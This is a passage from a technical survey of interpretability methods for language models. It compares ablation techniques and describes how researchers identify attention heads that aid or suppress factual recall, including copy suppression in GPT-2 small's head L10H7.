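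Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage. *Deletion* removes information that the model needed. *Spoofing* adds misleading information, which either makes the model treat the prompt as a different prompt or conflicts with what the other components supply. They introduced optimal ablation to measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. It replaces the head's output with the constant

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)$$

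where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the head's output fixed at $a$, and $L$ measures how far apart the two are. No other replacement that ignores the prompt can do less damage on average. A random replacement amounts to a mixture of constants. Each constant does at least as much damage as the best one, so the mixture does too.

There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, allows up to 1,000 training steps and stops early when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves.

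Li and Janson compared the methods on the task with Mary and John, using the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. The middle column below gives the damage under optimal ablation as a share of the damage under each method, for the median component. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components matches that of counterfactual ablation.

| Method | Optimal ablation's damage as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
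|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation did about nine times as much damage as replacing its output with the best constant. Li and Janson attribute the excess to spoofing. Part of it may arise simply because they fit the constant to the task's own prompts, so the constant can supply information that all the prompts share, such as that a name comes next.

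Optimal ablation needs care in a search for suppressing heads. Li and Janson measure damage as the distance from the intact model's predictions, which can't be negative, so it doesn't show whether recall improved. To find out, the researcher has to substitute $a^*$ and calculate the logit difference. *MIB* instead trains the constant to lower the language-modelling loss on the task, which favours constants that make the right answers more likely. Such a constant might raise the logits of all capitals, for example. Recall could then improve because of the constant, even if the head had never suppressed it.

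Off-distribution inputs should matter most for early layers, because more components read the altered stream. In GPT-2 small, a replacement in layer 0 reaches that layer's MLP and the heads and MLPs of 11 later layers, while one in the last layer reaches only an MLP and the final normalisation. Huang's results fit this. Four of the five heads whose zeroing most harmed the copying task were in layers 0 and 1. On average, zeroing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 and that of answers to unrelated arithmetic problems by about 0.27, so much of the damage was not specific to copying. Huang didn't run mean ablation, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from the unfamiliar zeros.

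### How much the choice changes real results

For components that contribute a lot to a prediction, the choice of replacement may hardly matter. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and divided it into 46,080 components, each a single unit in an MLP or a single channel within a head. For each prediction, Oskin identified a set of components responsible for it, then either removed that set or kept it and replaced everything else.

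| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set removed: predictions that changed | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Only the set kept: predictions that survived | 33% | 5% | 3% |

The three methods nearly agree in the first test because a large contribution disappears whatever replaces it. Whole heads can behave the same way. For five heads important to grade-school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports similar losses under zero ablation (40.6) and mean ablation (36.3).

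The second test gives very different results, partly because zeroing also removes contributions against the predicted token. In Oskin's model, these are typically 20 times as large as the net contribution in the token's favour. Zeroing everything outside the set removes most of them, so the model can predict the token even with little support for it. The same could happen on a smaller scale when a researcher zeroes many heads at once. If recall improves, the gain may come from removing widespread contributions against whatever the model predicts, rather than from removing a mechanism that suppresses facts.

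Zeroing does not explain all of Oskin's results. In a separate search for the smallest set of components that could reproduce a prediction, the median set size was 16 when the other components were zeroed and 18 when they were replaced with an estimate of what each layer normally passes on.

Removing components can also raise every logit at once because of the final normalisation. Oskin found that in some models, removal moved the answer's raw logit and its lead over the strongest competitor in opposite directions in up to 45% of cases. A rise in the raw logit after zeroing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head suppresses the answer.

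Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, compared groups of heads in models trained for mathematical reasoning. One group appeared only after that training, another only in the original model, and a third was active on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They zeroed about 5 to 10 heads at a time.

In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing the TriviaQA heads reduced the scores on all four reasoning benchmarks to 0, which looks more like a broken model than a loss of general knowledge. In the 7-billion-parameter model, zeroing any of the three groups raised the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 40.0% to at least 50.0%. The competition has only 30 problems, so ten points correspond to three problems. Because removing any of the groups raised the score, the increase is poor evidence that a particular group was suppressing correct answers.

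Park and colleagues also scaled one set of heads in a smaller mathematics model. Halving the heads' outputs raised the model's score on the MATH benchmark from 56 to 63, but multiplying the outputs by 1.3 also raised it, to 60. The first result alone would have suggested that these heads suppress correct answers, while the second alone would have suggested that they aid them.

For factual recall itself, Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, compared three replacements in GPT-2 small on 500 pairs of CounterFact prompts. They replaced the whole attention output or MLP output of a layer at the last token, rather than a single head. With *Y* for the intact logit difference and *Ỹ* for the logit difference after the replacement, their measure is

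$$S = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-\tilde Y)^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

The squared gap between the logit differences of two unrelated prompts averages 2Var(*Y*). A value of 1 therefore means that the intervention changed the score as much as swapping in another prompt's score would. Guo and colleagues treat anything above 1 as a warning of off-distribution inputs. The measure can't detect a sign flip because squaring discards the sign.

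| Block | Swapped with another prompt | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 MLP | 0.170 | 0.103 | 0.078 |
| Layer 9 attention | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.009 |

(The zero column comes from subtracting the differences that Guo and colleagues report.) Swapping did the most damage in both blocks, so a ranking based on zeroing can understate the importance of components that carry information about the prompt.

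The order of the other two methods is more surprising. If a component's contribution simply added to a fixed answer direction, its average squared effect would be the following:

- Zero ablation: the variance of the contribution plus the square of its mean.
- Mean ablation: the variance alone.
- Resampling: twice the variance.

In Guo and colleagues' own figures, zero ablation disturbed the score less than mean ablation did, although they describe mean ablation as the gentler method.

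One possible explanation is that the average gives later layers wrong information. Swapping the layer 0 MLP's output scored 0.214 when the donor prompt differed in both subject and relation, but only 0.081 when the relation was the same. The block therefore carries information about the relation, and an average over many relations may supply the wrong information, whereas zero supplies none. For layer 9 attention, the score instead fell when the donor shared the subject, from 0.067 to 0.014. Within the late layers, the method ranked L9H8 first, the head that Lv and colleagues found carrying country names.

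Random noise is a useful control. In the layer 0 MLP, Gaussian noise scored 0.101, against 0.181 for a matched donor in the main run. In layer 9 attention, it scored 0.033 against 0.044. A large part of a swap's effect may therefore come from disturbing the model in any way, although this comparison depends on the size of the noise.

### A rule for choosing

Mean ablation is a reasonable default for testing whether a head's response to a fact helps or hurts recall. The researcher should fix the reference set in advance and repeat the test with many donor prompts that differ only in the subject. Zero ablation suits the practical question of whether deleting the head would improve the model, because a deleted head writes nothing. On its own, it is a poor basis for claims about how a head handles facts, especially in early layers. Optimal ablation is most useful for comparing the importance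 of many heads, if the researcher trains the replacement constant to match the intact model's predictions and tests it on held-out prompts. Blocking attention can then show whether an effect depends on the subject's name.

If zero and mean ablation give opposite signs, the first thing to check is the head's average output. When nothing else in the model responds,

**effect under zero ablation − effect under mean ablation = the average output's contribution to the score**

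In the earlier example, the gap is −0.5 − 0.3 = −0.8, which is what the head writes on average. If the measured gap is close to the average output's direct contribution, the researcher can report that the head's usual output lowers the answer's score and its response to these prompts raises it, so the head shouldn't get a single label. If the gap is very different, later layers or the final normalisation are contributing to it, and neither number isolates what the head does.

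A disagreement between mean ablation and resampling needs a different check. In the simple sum, the two have the same average effect if the donors come from the mean's reference set. A difference in sign therefore suggests that there were too few donors, that the donors added misleading information, or that later layers responded unevenly. Looking at the answer's and the foil's logits separately can show whether the donors promoted the wrong answer. If the signs still differ with more donors, the experiment supports only a claim about a particular replacement, not the claim that the head suppresses or aids recall.

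## Finding the heads that aid recall

Once researchers have chosen the prompts, score and replacement value, they can look for heads that aid recall in three steps. They remove each head in turn, calculate how far each head's output points towards the answer, and then trace the routes by which that output reaches the prediction. Knowing roughly where in the model to look helps.

### Where recall happens

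*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the account of factual recall that most later work starts from. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", early MLPs first add facts about the Colosseum to the residual stream at the last token of its name. They can't pick out the relevant fact because the relation, "is in the country of", comes after the name, and a position receives nothing from later tokens. Attention then carries information about the relation to the last position. Finally, heads in later layers attend from the last position to the last token of the name and extract the country.

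Geva and colleagues also introduced attention knockout, which blocks attention from the last position to chosen tokens in a band of neighbouring layers. If the prediction gets worse, information from those tokens was probably reaching the last position through those layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeats the test in English and other languages. Blocking attention to either the subject or the relation hurt recall most in layers 10–20. Knockout narrows the search to a range of layers, but it can't show which heads carried the information because it affects every head in the band.

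### Removing one head at a time

Removing the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time gives 144 effects, which researchers usually plot as a grid of layers and heads. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers of 32 heads, so the same procedure gives 1,024. Each number is a total effect, so it includes how later components respond to the removal.

Heads with similar total effects can help in different ways. An early head that joins "Eiffel" to "Tower" may matter as much as a late head that writes "Paris", because without the early head the later layers lack the subject. Researchers can distinguish these cases by running the sweep twice, once removing heads at every position and once removing them only at the last position. The early head would matter only in the first sweep.

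With 144 tests in the sweep, one or two heads may stand out by chance, so the heads with the largest effects need a second test on held-out prompts. A head whose removal has almost no effect may still aid recall, since other heads may supply the same information.

### Measuring what each head writes

Direct logit attribution estimates every head's direct effect from a single run of the intact model. The matrix that produces the logits contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary, called its unembedding vector. A token's logit is the dot product of that vector with the normalised stream. Since the stream is a sum of outputs, the logit is a sum too, and each head has its own term:

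$$D_h(a) = \frac{(u_a - \bar u)\cdot h}{\sigma}$$

Here $h$ is the vector that the head adds at the last position, $u_a$ is the right answer's unembedding vector, $\bar u$ is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, and $\sigma$ is the number that the final normalisation divides the stream by. The normalisation also has fixed weights, which researchers fold into the unembedding vectors beforehand. Subtracting $\bar u$ gives the head's contribution to the mean-centred logit, while subtracting the foil's unembedding vector instead gives its contribution to the logit difference.

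Every head's term must use the same $\sigma$, computed from the complete stream. The terms for the starting vector, the 144 heads and the 12 MLPs then add up to the answer's logit, apart from fixed biases, so comparing the sum with the logit is a useful check on the code.

In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda divided each head's term further, by the token it reads from:

$$D_{h,j}(a) = \frac{A_{ij}\,(u_a - \bar u)\cdot W_O W_V x_j}{\sigma}$$

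We can split a head's contribution to a logit by the tokens it comes from. Given "Fact: Tom Brady plays the sport of", head L22H15 of Pythia-2.8B adds 0.89 to the logit of "football" from the player's name and 0.56 from the words about the sport, for a total of about 1.46.

A high attribution shows that the head's output points towards the answer, but not that the prediction depends on it, because later components can cancel that output. Lv and colleagues cite a four-layer model in which some heads erase the outputs of earlier ones. This erasure would not lower the earlier heads' attribution.

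A low attribution is just as ambiguous, because a head that writes "France" may add little directly to the logit of "Paris" yet be essential to a later MLP that turns the country into its capital. An MLP's direct effect on the logits can also be hard to interpret. When Lv and colleagues decoded the output of GPT-2 small's layer 10 MLP by itself, the country and the capital both had zero probability, even though adding that output to the residual stream put the capital ahead. They advise caution about decoding single components this way.

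### Separating the routes

Path patching can find these indirect contributions. The researcher first records every component's output in an intact run. In a second run, the researcher lets the replacement take effect along only one chosen route and holds components off that route at their recorded outputs.

Write $r$ for the final stream at the last position, $s(r)$ for the score it produces, and $h'$ for the replacement. The effect along the direct route is

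$$s(r) - s(r - h + h')$$

This is close to the direct attribution of $h$ minus that of $h'$, except that $\sigma$ can change. To test a route through a later MLP, the researcher gives the altered stream to that MLP alone. If its output changes from $m$ to $m'$, the effect along the route is

$$s(r) - s(r - m + m')$$

Suppose removing a head lowers the logit difference by 2.0. Path patching shows an effect of 0.4 along the direct route and 1.3 through the next MLP. The remaining 0.3 must come from other routes or from interactions between them. A researcher who used only direct attribution would see the 0.4 and might dismiss the head. (The effects of separate routes need not add up to the total, because MLPs and the final normalisation are not linear.)

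GPT-2 small has 10,440 pairs of a head and a later head or MLP that can read its output, not counting longer routes. Researchers therefore usually work backwards, first finding the components that affect the logits directly and then testing what feeds into them.

Path patching can still miss heads whose work overlaps. Lv and colleagues tried to find the earlier heads that cause L9H8 and L10H0 to attend to the country's name. They found many heads, each with a very small effect. They suspect that several routes do the same job, so blocking one lets another compensate.

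| Step | What it measures | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each head | Total effect on the score | How the head helps, or whether other heads could replace it |
| Direct logit attribution | How far the output points towards the answer | Whether later components use the output or cancel it |
| Path patching | Effect along a chosen route | The effect of routes that nobody tested |

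### Heads for subjects, relations and both

Chughtai and colleagues used attribution by source token to classify heads in Pythia-2.8B. They wrote 106 prompts by hand, covering ten relations with at most 15 subjects each. For each relation, they separately averaged each head's contribution from the subject's name and from the relation's words. They called a head a subject head if the name contributed more than ten times as much as the relation's words, a relation head if the reverse was true, and a mixed head otherwise. They acknowledge that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary.

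Subject heads extract particular kinds of attribute from a name, mostly regardless of the question. One of them still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Mixed heads also extract attributes from the name, and like the relation heads described earlier, they promote many answers of the requested kind. MLPs at the last position also promote many answers of the requested kind, without favouring the correct one.

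| Mechanism | Share of the ten heads with the largest direct contributions | Share of the answer's mean-centred logit |
|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 37% | 18% |
| Relation heads | 33% | 24% |
| Mixed heads | 30% | 27% |
| MLPs | | 30% |

Chughtai and colleagues excluded several suppressing components when they calculated the last column, so that column shows only how the support for the answer is divided.

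These results change the last stage of Geva and colleagues' account, in which the relation guides later heads to the right attribute. Chughtai and colleagues found only a few subject heads whose attention depended on the relation in an interpretable way, all of them concerned with countries. In most cases, the right answer scores highest because subject heads and relation heads both raise its score. For example, if subject heads add 2.0 to both "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and relation heads add 2.0 to both "Italy" and "Spain", then "Italy" gets 4.0 and the other two get 2.0 each. Either group alone would leave "Italy" tied with another answer.

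The model's actual predictions look much like this sum. For "Fact: The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", "France" has the highest logit. Among the wrong answers that Chughtai and colleagues checked, "Belgium", another country, ranked highest, followed by "Paris", another fact about the tower.

Removing a head could improve recall even if the head never lowers the right answer's logit. For example, a subject head that promotes "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan's country raises the probability of a wrong answer. Removing the head could make "USA" more probable, so it would count as a suppressing head when measured by log-probability. The same head aids recall on questions about his sport. Comparing the head's effects on the two relations, and checking the right answer's logit separately, would reveal this.

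### Why single removals look weak

In these figures, the three kinds of head supply 69% of the answer's logit. If twenty heads shared that equally, each would supply about 3.5%. Removing one would lower a logit of 15 by roughly 0.5, which is often too little to change the model's answer. Later components may also offset part of the loss through the self-repair mentioned earlier.

Chughtai and colleagues therefore removed whole groups of heads, cutting only their direct paths to the logits. They measured the loss, the negative log-probability of the right answer, so higher values mean worse recall. The table shows the losses for four of the relations, calculated from the percentage increases they reported.

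| Relation | Intact | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays the sport of | 0.68 | 0.79 | 2.41 | 3.03 | 3.97 |
| Is in the country of | 0.51 | 1.79 | 4.13 | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Has the capital city of | 1.41 | 2.36 | 4.32 | 2.69 | 4.55 |
| Has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | 4.65 | 1.77 | 2.71 | 4.63 |

For capitals, removing the relation heads reduces the answer's typical probability from about 24% to 1.3%. For macronutrients, removing the relation heads has little effect, but removing the subject heads greatly reduces the answer's probability. An average over all ten relations would hide this difference. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the relations have so few subjects.

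The measured effect of removing relation heads also depends on what replaces their output. When Chughtai and colleagues swapped the outputs of the five leading relation heads between prompts about different athletes, performance did not fall on average, because the swapped outputs still promote sports. But cutting the direct routes of the relation heads for sports raised the loss from 0.68 to 2.41. Swapping therefore makes the heads seem unimportant, as would mean ablation with a narrow reference set.

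### The country–capital task in GPT-2 small

Lv and colleagues examined one relation in more detail. They replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over their 225 prompts and used path patching to measure the effect on the capital's logit. L9H8 and L10H0 had the largest positive effects. Lv and colleagues call these effects direct, but they took the method from Wang and colleagues, whose version let changes pass through MLPs. If Lv and colleagues kept that feature, the effects include the results of later MLPs processing the country's name.

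These two heads write the country's name more strongly the more they attend to it, with a correlation of 0.77 for L9H8 and 0.90 for L10H0. Lv and colleagues describe this as passing an argument, as if the model called a function such as get_capital("France") and the heads supplied "France".

L9H8's matrices also perform part of the function by mapping some countries to their capitals. For some countries, this works even on the initial vector, before any layer has added to it. The mapping therefore doesn't depend entirely on earlier MLPs enriching the name, unlike in the account by Geva and colleagues. L10H0 has no such mapping.

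The heads' outputs then reach the MLP in layer 9. To see how the MLP uses them, Lv and colleagues approximated its output as a weighted sum of the layer's 12 head outputs, the incoming stream and a constant vector. L9H8 had the largest weight of any head, at only +0.08. Ten of the other eleven heads had negative weights, down to −0.64 for L9H11, so the MLP cancels part of their output. The MLP therefore makes L9H8 stand out mainly by weakening most of the other heads, and much less by amplifying L9H8 itself.

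The same fit supports the claim that the layer 10 MLP turns the country into the capital. In the plane containing the two words' unembedding vectors, Lv and colleagues found that the fitted constant had a cosine similarity of 0.946 with the direction from the country to the capital (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.361 for the MLP's full output. For any single country, a random direction in the plane would match or beat 0.946 about one time in ten, so the finding is convincing only if it holds across many countries. The rise in the capital's probability after this MLP is stronger evidence. The last layer then lowers that probability.

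Several further tests show how far the result extends:

- With the country before the word "capital", as in "France's capital is", L9H8 and L10H0 still mattered. L7H8 and L11H2 became more influential, and after layer 9 the country's probability reached only about 5%, compared with 50% for the original wording.
- With solved examples in the prompt, L8H11 also carried the country's name, one layer earlier.
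- On questions about which company developed a product, L10H0 stayed active but L9H8 did not.
- In larger models, other heads played the same part: L19H15 in OPT-1.3B, and L19H8 and L21H15 in Llama-2-7B.

Carrying the subject's name to the last position therefore seems to be a common role, even though different heads perform it.

The dataset is still small and uniform. All 15 countries are well known, including France, Japan and Egypt, so the results provide little evidence about obscure facts. The 15 original templates differ only in their opening words, and all end with "the capital of X is". They test the effect of a preamble rather than different ways to ask the question, which is why the version with reversed word order matters. The model also often gave a continuation such as "not" a higher probability than the name of the capital, so the experiments show what makes capitals more likely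 in a model that usually doesn't output them.

### Tests in other models

Relation heads were less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, which is larger than the model Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied. L26H6 attended only to the relation's words but still favoured basketball for Michael Jordan and soccer for David Beckham. They suspected that earlier heads had already copied facts about the player to those words. When they blocked attention from the relation's words to the name, L26H6 promoted much the same sports for every player. A head's attention pattern is therefore an unreliable guide to which facts it uses, especially in larger models.

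*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studies facts that change over time, such as who held an office in a given year, in four open models. On one route, the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name comes to reflect the year, and heads that respond to the relation read the year from there. The paper tests these heads with cross-fitted ablation, choosing heads on one part of the data and testing them on another. What the heads read from the subject's last token mattered for predictions that the model had originally got right. On a separate route, the last position reads the year directly, and MLPs there use it to favor the right answer. The models used both routes for most questions, and the routes' contributions added up, as in the account by Chughtai and colleagues.

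How much a single head matters may also depend on the relation. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a relation's specificity, estimated from the range of answers it allows, predicts how concentrated the relevant features are in individual heads. The same sweep could therefore find a clear leading head for one relation and many weak ones for another. Model design matters too. The Qwen-based models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* rely more on attention and may not share GPT-2 small's division of labour.

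### Heads that read the answer from the prompt

Some heads help a model answer questions by finding the answer in the text, and they need not contribute to factual recall. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, tested this difference in six models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and OLMo-3.1 families. The models have 8 to 32 billion parameters and are larger and newer than most models studied in this field.

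Gema and colleagues inserted a short statement into texts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asked questions that required the model to understand the statement rather than copy matching words. Their method, LOCOS, uses direct logit attribution by source token. A head's score is its contribution to the answer's logit from the inserted statement, minus its contribution from an equal length of the surrounding text. Earlier methods look for heads that attend to the same token the model then produces, so they can miss a head that attends to "Eiffel Tower" but raises the logit of "Yuki", the name the question asks for.

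Each head was disabled by replacing its query, the vector that determines where it attends, with an average over 50 trials. The effect was then measured on 800 held-out trials using ROUGE-L, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer.

| Heads disabled in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 5 highest by LOCOS | 0.321 |
| 50 highest by LOCOS | 0.000 |
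| 50 highest by an earlier attention-based method | 0.292 |
| Random heads, up to 50 | 0.358–0.402 |

Disabling 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. The models still performed near their original level on three tasks that need no supporting text: naming the country a city belongs to, answering 100 general-knowledge questions about popular subjects, and doing simple sums. So in these models, the heads that matter most for finding an answer in a long text are not essential for recalling a well-known fact.

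The contrast is probably less clear than it looks, because the intervention disrupts the heads less on short questions. With an average query, a head spreads its attention roughly evenly over the text, so a 12-token statement inserted in a 3,000-token text gets 0.4% of the attention, while a one-token city name in a 20-token question gets 5%. A disabled head could therefore still pass on some information about the city but almost none from the long text. Replacing the heads' outputs instead of their queries would make the comparison fairer. The published comparison also averages results on the two kinds of factual question with results on the sums, which could hide a modest loss of recall.

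LOCOS can also miss heads that act through later components, a common weakness of direct attribution. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads by activation patching instead, the top ten shared only two heads with the LOCOS top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore claim only that the LOCOS heads are important as a group.

To show that the two abilities are fully separate, we would also need the reverse result, that disabling the heads that matter for recall leaves reading from the prompt intact. In GPT-2 small, disabling L10H0 would probably impair reading from the prompt too, since that head contributes both to recalling capitals and to the task with Mary and John.

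## Finding the heads that suppress an answer

The sweep that finds aiding heads also finds heads whose removal raises the recall score. Such a head may directly lower the right answer's logit. It may instead raise a rival's logit, like the subject head that promotes "basketball" when the question is about Michael Jordan's country. Or it may affect neither logit directly but change what a later component does. Only the first case is suppression in the ordinary sense, so a candidate needs further tests after the sweep.

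### Four tests of a candidate

If a head directly suppresses the right answer, direct logit attribution should show that it contributes negatively to the right answer's mean-centred logit and to that answer's lead over the foil. If the contribution is close to zero but removing the head still raises the score, the head must be acting through later components or on other tokens.

Splitting the head's contribution by source token shows where the negative part comes from. Attention weights alone can be misleading, because a token that gets little attention can still contribute a lot. If most of the negative part comes from the first token, the head is not responding to the fact.

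**Weights.** Researchers can calculate what a head would write if it put all its attention on a given token $t$:

$$E_{v,t} = u_v \cdot W_O W_V\, e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector that represents $t$ early in the model, $u_v$ is the unembedding vector of token $v$, and $E_{v,t}$ is the amount the head adds to the logit of $v$ when it attends to $t$, ignoring the final normalisation. If $E_{t,t}$ is among the lowest values for most tokens $t$, the head lowers the logit of whatever token it attends to. A head that suppressed facts would instead lower the logit of "Paris" in particular when it attended to "France". This calculation uses no prompts, so the result can't be an accident of the dataset.

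Templates about capitals show only a small part of what a head does. Removing the head on ordinary web text, and looking at where the predictions change most, can reveal a more general function that happens to hurt recall on the templates.

### Copy suppression in head L10H7

McDougall and colleagues ran all four kinds of test on L10H7, one of the two negative name movers in GPT-2 small. They describe its main job as copy suppression, which has three steps:

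1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they favour "love".
2. L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love".
3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which lets "war" win.

Without the head, the model continues with "love and love", as McDougall, Conmy and Rushing explain in a blog post about the work.

To see how common this is, they mean-ablated the head on OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, all three steps were visible: one of the ten most probable tokens before the head acted was already in the text, that token was among the two the head attended to most, and it was among the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

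Most of the head's effect is direct. Cutting its direct path to the logits raised the average loss by 0.0102, while cutting all its indirect paths raised it by 0.0016. Both increases are small compared with the model's loss of about 3.03, so even this well-studied head makes little difference to the average prediction.

The weights support the third step. For 84.70% of the tokens in GPT-2 small's vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten whose logits the head would lower most when attending to it. The exceptions were largely function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, tokens that received more than 10% of the head's attention were among the ten it suppressed most in 78.24% of cases.

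For the second step, McDougall and colleagues calculated an attention score from the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends:

$$S_{p,t} = (W_Q\, u_p) \cdot (W_K\, e_t)$$

This is the score that the head gives to token $t$ when the stream at the last position contains only a prediction of token $p$. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the predicted token got the highest score. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to produce logits, so the head could be matching identical tokens rather than responding to predictions. A control experiment replaced $u_p$ with the vector that represents $p$ as an input. The match became much weaker, which counts against that explanation.

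### How much of the head this explains

A mechanism can be real and still account for only part of what a head does. McDougall and colleagues therefore removed everything from L10H7 except copy suppression and measured how much of its influence survived. Their ablation has two parts:

- It keeps the head's output from a source token only if that token is among the 5% of tokens in the text that the model most strongly predicts at that point. Averages replace the output from all the others.
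- From what remains, it keeps only the component along the source token's own unembedding vector, and only if that component is negative.

If the head attends to "love", for example, all that survives is the lowering of "love". They then compared the model's predictions with those of the intact model, using KL divergence averaged over the text:

$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect mean-ablated}}}$$

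A value of 100% means that keeping only copy suppression reproduces the intact model exactly, while 0% means that it matches the intact model no better than removing the head's direct effect does.

| What the ablation restricts | Effect explained |
|---|---|
| Only which source tokens count | 95.2% |
| Only what the head writes | 81.1% |
| Both | 76.9% |

The share of the effect that the restricted head recovers depends on the measure. It is 76.9% by KL divergence and 82% by the average change in loss, but only 45% by the absolute change at each token, where gains and losses can't cancel. L10H7 has the highest KL divergence score, but several other late heads in the model also score above 50% even though they aren't known for copy suppression. This makes 76.9% less impressive than it would be if unrelated heads scored zero.

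McDougall and colleagues had less success with a stricter test, in which they recalculated the head's attention using only the component of the stream that points towards each candidate token. This recovered 25% of the effect. Allowing for related word forms, and fitting a scale and an offset for every token, raised this to 61%. The head must therefore use information in the stream beyond the prediction, but the researchers don't know what it is.

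The allowance for related forms exists because, in 42% of the cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed but wasn't first. The most suppressed token was usually a variant of it, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons".

They also found that L10H7 improved predictions on average but made them worse on almost as many tokens as it made them better. Most heads in the last three layers had a harmful direct effect on more than 25% of tokens, and L8H10 and L9H5 were harmful on the majority. Because useful heads often lower the right answer's probability, a researcher who tests enough heads on a narrow set of prompts will probably find some that seem to suppress the answer.

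McDougall and colleagues also examined calibration. A calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives a token a probability of 0.7. Most heads concentrate probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spreads it out more than any other head, and their plot shows it reducing overconfidence. However, they write that removing its direct effect tips the model from overconfident to underconfident, which would mean the head increases confidence. The plot is consistent with the head spreading out probability, so the written statement may be a slip. They caution that better calibration could be a by-product of the mechanism rather than the reason for it.

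### Anti-induction heads and larger models

An induction head continues repeated sequences. If "Barack Obama" appeared earlier and the text has just reached "Barack" again, the head attends to "Obama" and raises its logit. Researchers at Anthropic also found heads that attend in the same way but lower the logit. McDougall and colleagues call these anti-induction heads. Copy suppression would explain them. After an induction head predicts "Obama", a later head would lower its logit because the word is both predicted and already in the text.

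To test this, McDougall and colleagues scored heads from several model families on repeated sequences of random tokens and on the task with Mary and John. Among heads that lowered the right token on both tasks, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 stood out on both. Random sequences contain no facts or grammar, so a head that suppresses the right continuation there can't be responding to either. The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds because it leaves out heads that lowered the right token on only one task.

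The evidence becomes thinner as models grow:

- In GPT-2 medium, the weight test picked out two heads most clearly, and both were among the three that most lowered the right name.
- In Pythia models of up to about 6 billion parameters, some heads had the same behaviour in a weaker form.
- In Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, the strongest candidates were L26H28 and L30H24, with much smaller direct effects than L10H7. On the task with Mary and John, there was no clear division between heads that raised the right name and heads that lowered it.

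McDougall and colleagues suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression among them. They found no other head as clean as L10H7 and say they lack a mechanistic understanding of copy suppression in the larger models. A researcher who finds a suppressing head in a modern model therefore can't assume that it works like L10H7.

### What copy suppression can do to a recalled fact

In "The capital of France is", a head that suppresses copying can attend to "France" but not to "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. Lv and colleagues found that "France" was more probable than "Paris" after layer 9 of GPT-2 small. This should activate L10H7, because the model is predicting a token that is already in the prompt. The head should then make "France" less likely, which helps "Paris".

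Suppose that without the head, the final logits would be 6 for "France", 5 for "Paris" and 3 for "London", and that the head lowers the logit for "France" by 2 and changes nothing else. If these were the only three tokens, the result would be as follows.

| | "France" | "Paris" | "London" | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the head | 4 | 5 | 3 | 67% |
| Without the head | 6 | 5 | 3 | 26% |

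Removing the head would make the model answer "France", but the logit difference between "Paris" and "London" would stay at 2. To detect this kind of help, researchers need to measure log-probability or use a foil from the prompt.

This prediction follows from the mechanism, and a real model could behave differently. L10H7 acts just before the layer 10 MLP, which turns the country into its capital. If that MLP responds to how strongly the residual stream points towards "France", lowering "France" could also weaken the conversion. The head's direct effect would then oppose its effect through the MLP, and only comparing its direct and total effects could show which is larger.

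Copy suppression can lower a correct answer if part of the answer is in the prompt. The capital of Mexico is Mexico City, so the right first token after "The capital of Mexico is" is "Mexico", the very token that the head should suppress. Panama and Guatemala pose the same problem. Solved examples can do it too, if an earlier answer happens to be right again for the new question. Removing the head could improve recall on all these prompts without revealing anything about stored facts. (Conflict prompts create the reverse situation, because they put a wrong answer in the text.)

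To claim that L10H7 suppresses the fact itself, a researcher would have to show that the head lowers "Paris" when it attends to "France". A quick first check is to use the weight calculation to see how low "Paris" ranks among the tokens the head would suppress, and whether other capitals rank equally low.

### Suppression without a single culprit

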